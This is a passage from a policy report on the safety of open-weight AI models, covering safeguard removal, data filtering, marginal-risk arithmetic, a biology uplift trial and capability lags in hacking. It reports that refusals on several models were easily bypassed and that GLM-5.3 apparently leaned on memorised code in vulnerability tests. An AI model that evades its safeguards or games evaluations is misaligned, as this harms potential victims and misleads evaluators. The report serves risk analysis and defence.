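CAISI treats all of these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what users could get through prompts, and anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI easily bypassed those refusals.

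The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together and published their first results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, and the test was different from the ones gpt-oss failed, but the result suggests how quickly OpenAI's reassurance about weak capabilities could go out of date.

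The K3 assessment was preliminary and did not cover biology. It also can't show whether K3's safeguards are worse than those of closed American models, because the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' capabilities.

These models are permissive because of how Z.ai and Moonshot chose to train them, not because the companies published the weights. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss, which refuses far more.

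### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something harmful, removing its refusals won't reveal how. Some researchers try to delete harmful knowledge after training, a method called unlearning, but it has not worked well so far. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. It describes technical protections for open-weight models in general as immature.

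Filtering the training data seems more promising. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on text without most of the material on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a gentler filter used a small AI model to review the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

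The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dual-use biology. They also substantially resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights). Safeguards added after the main training had generally not lasted more than a few dozen steps. This makes sense because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, rather than just get it to use what it already knows, as with a model that relies on ordinary refusals.

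The attacker can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous material in documents supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, helped, but no defence they tested withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied documents. Filtering may therefore stop a beginner who doesn't know what to look for, but do much less against someone who already has the right papers.

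The experiments also used small models that were not meant to compete with the best of their size, and the biology test used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives another reason for caution. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose biology data had not been cut this way.

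Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, think the different results may be due to how the data was filtered. Filtering seems to have a lasting effect when it removes material on a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a niche topic. When it removes only half of a dataset, a large model may still learn enough from the rest. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

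Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it. A developer that wants one model for vaccine researchers and another for the public would have to train both, at enormous cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, which did the research with Anthropic. Amodei cites the method as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

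Their method adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to an ordinary model for each dangerous subject. Training on text about virology always updates the virology module, but only sometimes updates the weights that all subjects share. The developer can later delete the module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. With four modules, one training run gives the developer 16 possible versions of the model, depending on which modules are kept. A developer of open models could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights.

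Roland and colleagues measure knowledge of a subject by how well a model predicts text about it. A score of 1 means the model does as well as a normal model, and 0.6 means it does as well as a normal model that is 60% of the way through training. In a small experiment on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it had lost. Models trained on filtered stories scored 0.99 and 0.65. A model can still score 0.61 on a topic it has lost because much of predicting any story is knowing English.

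They also trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, using separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code). Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the modular method needed one training run to produce the five versions they compared, where filtering needed five. When the researchers removed half of the labels that identify dangerous text, the modular method did better than filtering, with an average score of 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, against 0.85 for filtering. This could matter in practice because nobody can label every dangerous document on the internet. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject, but they have not confirmed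 this.

The deleted knowledge was also much harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning. However, the simulated attacker trained on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the maximum used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should be able to recover some of the knowledge. An attacker could presumably also give the model documents containing the knowledge, which worked with filtered models.

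The method worked at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the effect of deleting a module grew with size. But the researchers ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes, and Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger than the largest model tested. They don't yet know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

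### How often closed models fail

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who get ten tries can bypass the safeguards of major models about half the time. The figure comes from tests that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period. In one study, members of the public found more than 60,000 successful attacks. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the published demonstrations of harmful retraining used such services.

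This 50% comes from people trying to trick a model that still has its safeguards, whereas the altered Kimi K2.5 refused 5% of requests after someone had removed most of its safeguards, so the two figures are not directly comparable. More importantly, a closed developer may notice a successful attack, block the method and ban the account. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can upload the altered copy, which other people can then use without any skill at evading safeguards.

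Closed models are far from secure, but their developers can keep making attacks more difficult. How much that protects the public depends on whether they watch for misuse and respond quickly.

### The investment objection

Some opponents of open release worry more about investment than misuse. Stout recounts that after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Ball argues that they discourage investment in frontier models. A company that spends billions on training expects to earn the money back while its model is better than the alternatives. If a free model nearly catches up within a few months, the company has less time to recover its spending, and investors have less reason to fund the next model. Ball also predicts that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state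 providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism".

Stout replies that cheap or free products do not necessarily stop investment. Like Brookings, he points to Linux, which companies used to build profitable phones and cloud services. In his view, AI companies can likewise earn money from applications, distribution and models better suited to particular jobs. He argues that free alternatives are not much of a threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that customers who switch have decided the best models are not worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. Stout thinks Ball can't claim both that frontier models are very valuable and that free models will eliminate the investment needed to build them.

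Those two claims are compatible. A frontier model could be worth a great deal to society while its developer loses money on it, because others can offer something similar before the developer has recovered its costs. Patents exist partly to deal with this problem in other industries. Linux is a weak guide here too, since no single organisation had to pay for it up front.

But Ball's prediction needs evidence that investment is falling, and the available figures don't show that. Krikorian, citing Mozilla's research, says open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. Closed developers therefore still receive nearly all the revenue. They might receive more without free competitors, but that doesn't show they can't afford to train new models. Some of the competition comes from distillation, which a closed developer can try to prevent by securing its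 API whether or not its rivals publish their weights.

Even if Ball is right that open weights slow frontier progress, whether that is bad depends on what one expects frontier models to do. An investor would lose money, but someone who accepts the fourth premise might welcome the delay.

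## Marginal risk: what a release adds to dangers that already exist

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds compared with what would have happened without it. The four premises of the safety case leave out this comparison. Someone who writes scam emails with an open-weight model might otherwise have used a closed model, copied a template from a forum or written them himself. The release makes things worse only if those alternatives would have worked less well or put him off trying.

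The main source for the idea of marginal risk in this debate is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. The definition leaves out accidents, such as a model giving a well-meaning user bad medical advice.

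### Six steps, applied to the search for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and what stands in the way. One of their examples is an attacker who uses AI to find flaws in software.

1. Identify the threat. A lone hacker, a small group or a state searches programs automatically for flaws to exploit.
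2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
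4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models this way. Closed models could do the job too. Given the same faulty code, both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 noticed that it might write more data into memory than there was room for. A closed developer would also struggle to tell whether the person asking was a programmer or a thief.
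5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, and must invest in using them. Better models must not change the balance dramatically.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps gave the opposite answer for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open image model let people with no skill make them of a specific person. Developers of closed models could enforce guardrails against this, while users of open models could easily get around them. The open models also ran on a phone or a laptop, so restricting access was no longer realistic. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so that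 alone can't settle how much risk a release adds.

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws can no longer be relied on, and the sixth step shows where it is out of date. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network in July 2026 went far beyond spotting one error in a few lines of code. This doesn't prove that the marginal risk is now high, because closed models and defenders' tools have improved as well.

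The fourth step also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. An analyst can compare a release with the world as it is, or with a more restricted release of the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming, in the second comparison, that closed models are safe. The analyst has to account for how well the models' safeguards work in practice, including how often people get past them.

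### What studies left out and what later work added

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. A 2023 paper on biological weapons clearly defined the threat as untrained people obtaining pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But it did not examine how such a person would proceed without a model, compare the model's help with what was on the internet, or give evidence on how easily the same person could trick a closed model. A paper on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but writing probably costs little compared with running fake accounts and avoiding moderation. The one complete study was on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It estimated how common such material already was, traced most of it to an openly available image model, and assessed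 the legal and technical defences.

One study per category is a small sample. Several of the paper's authors also worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, so a study that fails to show added risk doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI used a version of this idea before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology, because it could do little after publication. They retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might and compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. They didn't retrain those three, though a real attacker could have, so the comparison probably overstates what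 gpt-oss added, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to publish.

Zhang has tried to improve the first step, because developers often describe the attacker too vaguely. He describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money, and how long they are prepared to work. He wants evaluators to specify these before a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a drug trial. Otherwise a developer could test with one kind of attacker and draw conclusions about another. A model that adds nothing for a trained virologist may add a lot for a chemistry student. A model may also help an expert more than a novice, because the expert is better at noticing when it is wrong.

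### Marginal risk as a subtraction

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their definition amounts to a subtraction. Divide the people who might misuse a model into groups. The expected harm from each group is the number of people in it (N), multiplied by the share who try (a), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the loss from each success (L). Add up the groups for a world with the release, then do the same for a world without it, and subtract:

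Marginal risk = Σ (N × a × p × L) with the release − Σ (N × a × p × L) without it

A release helps some groups more than others. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, produced the framework together. They point out that the groups affect each other, since ordinary users can download a copy whose safeguards a professional team has already removed. An analyst who estimates each group's chance of success separately will miss this.

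Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so ten succeed on average. A new open-weight model raises the chance to 1.4%. Now fourteen succeed on average, so the release seems to have added four successful attacks.

Now suppose 70% of the attackers already get equally good help elsewhere, perhaps from an older open model or a closed one that they have learned to trick. Those 700 people already succeed 1.4% of the time, for 9.8 successes, and the other 300 succeed 1% of the time, for three. The total before the release is 12.8, so the release adds only 1.2. There are 14 successful attacks after the release in both cases, but the release causes fewer of them in this one.

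Defenders can use the model too, so the next step is to subtract the harm they prevent with it. If it lets them stop 5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the 14 successes fall to 13.3, and the release adds a net 0.5. If it lets them stop 10%, the total falls to 12.6, which is fewer than before the release. But defenders may also have equally good help elsewhere, and an analyst who discounts the attackers' gain for this reason has to discount the defenders' gain too. The open model clearly added something in Hugging Face's July investigation, because closed models had refused the work.

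Even this leaves out benefits unrelated to attacks, such as cheaper software and better research. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to weigh these benefits against the added risk, or to assess dangers nobody has thought of.

In practice, most of the numbers are missing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track how far open-weight models spread and what people do with them. That makes it hard to estimate how many people try to misuse one. A release could also increase that number, for instance by making an attack look easy, and tests of a model's capabilities won't detect the increase.

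### When small additions accumulate

If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, together they raise it by about 63%, because each increase applies to a larger total than the last. A developer could reasonably call any one of these increases minor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. The 2026 report repeats the warning and adds that estimating how a release will change risk is complex and depends on the context.

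Earlier open releases make the problem worse because they become part of the baseline. In the invented example, the 70% who already had help may have got it from last year's open model. That model makes this year's release look safer, and this year's will do the same for next year's. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope. They think comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but that developers should not decide whether to release a model openly by comparing it only with earlier open releases.

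Comparisons with closed models have a different weakness, because the closed model may change. Suppose a developer justifies an open release by showing that people can already get the same help from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. If the closed developer fixes the problem three months later, the open weights remain available even though the justification no longer holds.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also leave no one responsible for the harm. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and publishing either one or both would give attackers four extra successes. If both publish, each can truthfully say that its release added nothing because the other model was available anyway, even though the two releases together added four successes. Ten companies could each justify publishing in the same way.

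The calculation is still correct for a company that knows its rival will publish, because holding back wouldn't prevent those four successes. Marginal risk measures what one release changes when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. A government that writes a rule for all the companies changes everyone's behaviour at once, so it needs to look at the total.

The risk of rare catastrophes is also hard to estimate. The absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that it is not evidence of safety, which goes slightly too far. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one 97% of the time. Yet if that disaster killed a million people, it could easily account for most of the expected harm. Capability tests can't rule out such a disaster either. Zhang quotes David Krueger,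 a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who told parliament in February 2026 that such tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Fixed baselines and repeated tests

The usual reply to the accumulation problem is to keep the concept of marginal risk but fix the baseline. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk and compare releases against that. A moving baseline would treat every 5% rise in risk the same, however many came before it. With a fixed limit 25% above the starting point, the first four rises would stay below the limit and the fifth would cross it, at about 28%.

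A fixed limit is better for measuring how much risk society has taken on, but it is awkward for deciding what to do next. Suppose four companies' releases have already reached the limit, and a fifth company wants to publish a model no more capable than theirs. Blocking it would prevent very little harm and would reward the companies that released first. A limit only works well if people act before someone crosses it, or if they respond by strengthening defences as well as stopping releases. The 2025 report makes the second point, that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

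Tse and colleagues want developers to compare a release with existing tools and closed models, and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They say developers should not rely on an old safety assessment after a material change in the training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release, but should retest whatever the change affects. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

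Their rule for how much testing to do is less convincing. Releases that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those that match them get standard tests, and those well below them get simplified tests. The baseline again moves with the best closed models, so if those improve quickly, an open model could be more dangerous than anything available a year ago and still qualify for light testing. The amount of testing should depend at least partly on what the model can do. The triggers for testing also concern changes the developer makes, but a released model may become more dangerous because outsiders connect it to better tools.

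The framework cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then offered the model more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company is describing its own conduct, but the order makes sense because it could still have changed its mind at every stage except the last.

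### How little anyone has measured in biology

For biological weapons, the chance of success is the term in the formula that researchers can most easily test. They take people without laboratory experience, give some of them AI, and see who gets further. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, the largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory.

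Researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with both the internet and AI models. Each participant worked independently on five tasks. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) made up the core of a process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

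Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

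The models didn't help more partly because they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show someone how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to learn from text.

The trial can't show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that range applied to the 1,000 imaginary attackers, ten of whom succeeded without AI, the effect of AI could be anywhere from about three fewer successes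 to about 16 more.

These results are for novices using mid-2025 models. A trained biologist might gain more, and newer models might make fewer mistakes with DNA. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also provides little evidence about open release. It used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, so participants faced fewer protections than the public would. It compared people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone. Marginal risk is the difference in danger between a world that already has closed models and older open ones and the same world with one more open model. Even if AI doubled everyone's chances of success,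 a new open model might add almost nothing if people could already get that help, but it might add nearly the whole effect if closed models' safeguards worked well and earlier open models were poor at biology.

To measure the effect of a release, researchers would need to compare two groups that both had the internet, existing open-weight models, and closed models with their normal safeguards and account bans. One group would also get the new open-weight model with its refusals removed. The difference between the groups' success rates would estimate how much the release adds to the chance of success. A third group with only the internet would provide a fixed baseline, so that successive trials could measure the total increase from AI models as well as the increase from the latest release.

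Such a trial would be difficult to run properly. Researchers can't ethically have novices make a dangerous virus, so they have to use safe stand-ins. But a closed model's safeguards may let through requests about a safe virus. The closed models would then help both groups, and the new open model would seem to add less than it really does. To prevent this, the closed models' developers would have to set their filters to treat the stand-ins as dangerous.

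The trial would also have to be much bigger. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. They could use fewer people if they measured progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues also did. The trial would still measure only the chance of success, because volunteers in a supervised laboratory can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

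## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

How much danger an open-weight release adds depends partly on how far ahead closed models already are. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

An open model's lag on a single score is the time between its release and the earlier date when a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag doesn't measure that nine-point gap.

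### Four months, or six

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many more tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

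The length of the lag depends on what "clearly" means. Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

The rule matters in cases like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI gives K2.6 a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, so it could be the better model. The rule favors open models, and probably favors those with the fewest test results most, because their scores are the least certain.

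The average score difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months therefore looks like the low end of the range the data support. Edwards and Emberson also point out that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which would make the true gap larger.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. Open models therefore have not been catching up in general ability.

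These averages include the wait between open releases. An open model that is three months behind when it appears will be five months behind two months later if nobody publishes a better open one. Only the lag on the day of release shows how long defenders had before a particular ability became public.

### The hacking tests of July 2026

In July, AISI measured how far two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail closed ones at hacking. It gave them 70 tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that normally require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

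The models also attempted The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Kimi K3 later completed once. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, either because it couldn't manage the next hacking step or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan.

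AISI concluded that the two open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer network exercises than separate tasks.

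Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading US models in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Part of that test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against an average of about 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on any of the flaws. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models.

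K3 completed the exercise once in ten attempts, which suggests a much shorter lag. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted security model, first finished it in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* identifies GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. K3 finished in July, about three months after Mythos Preview. But the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times out of ten, far more often than K3.

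Which figure matters depends on the attacker. One success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught, but an attacker whose first mistake will set off an alarm needs reliability. Repeated attempts also cost less with open models. AISI put the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

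The US models ran without their outer safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do, which may be very different from what an ordinary user can get them to do. An attacker with an ordinary Claude account would face filters that K3 doesn't have, and might do better with K3 even though it is the weaker model. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

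### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI uses a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ, from all the results together. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

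p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On CAISI's charts, a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at programming.

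The gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models varies by test. It scored 98.6% on a set of school competition problems, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 and less than two points below GPT-5.5, the best closed model on that test. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Private tests are more informative because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities open models have matched.

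Distillation might explain some of the unevenness. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 could have picked up Claude's general skills without its hacking skills.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, has since overtaken K3 at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute independently found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice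 the exploit-writing ability of the previous model (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

Other tests of GLM-5.3 show a wider gap. The security company Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article reports CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind leading US systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. Open models also trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

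| Published | Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | Best at each date, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
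| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | Best available | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The hacking figures don't show a steady trend after 2025, and different testers' estimates for the same model differ by more than two months. The gap between open and closed models therefore can't be estimated much more precisely than roughly four to seven months.

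The underlying scores may also overstate what models can do. In another Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without searching for a flaw, so it may do worse on software it has never seen. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so remembered code probably distorts estimates of ability more than estimates of the lag.

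### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time. If they can use the best closed models while attackers have only weaker open ones, they can repair software before the attackers catch up. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

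Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix, distributes it and gets them to install it. Suppose defenders find a flaw one month after a closed model appears, and an equally capable open model arrives in month five. By then, a browser that updates itself within weeks will be safe, but a hospital scanner updated once a year will probably still have the flaw. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

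Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, and anyone who reads a change can try to work out which flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 on this task for six Firefox releases. The model produced working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. So a large batch of fixes may put people who update slowly in more danger, even though it protects those who update quickly.

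Defenders therefore benefit from a longer lag only if they also speed up their updates. Z.ai's safety testing delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can test a model in two weeks, but the rest of the world can't repair its software that quickly. In June, cybersecurity leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

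The lag can also have a lasting benefit. As long as closed models stay ahead, defenders can keep checking new software with a better model than attackers can download. But this helps only the defenders that closed developers give access to, and only if attackers can't get past the safeguards on closed models.

A delay of a few months is worth much less in biology, where defences can't be sent out like a software update. Amodei expects defences against a new pandemic weapon to take years even in the best case, so a six-month lag would cover only the start of that work. We also can't infer the lag in biology from the hacking results, which AISI says don't support conclusions about other abilities.

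### When a lag stops mattering

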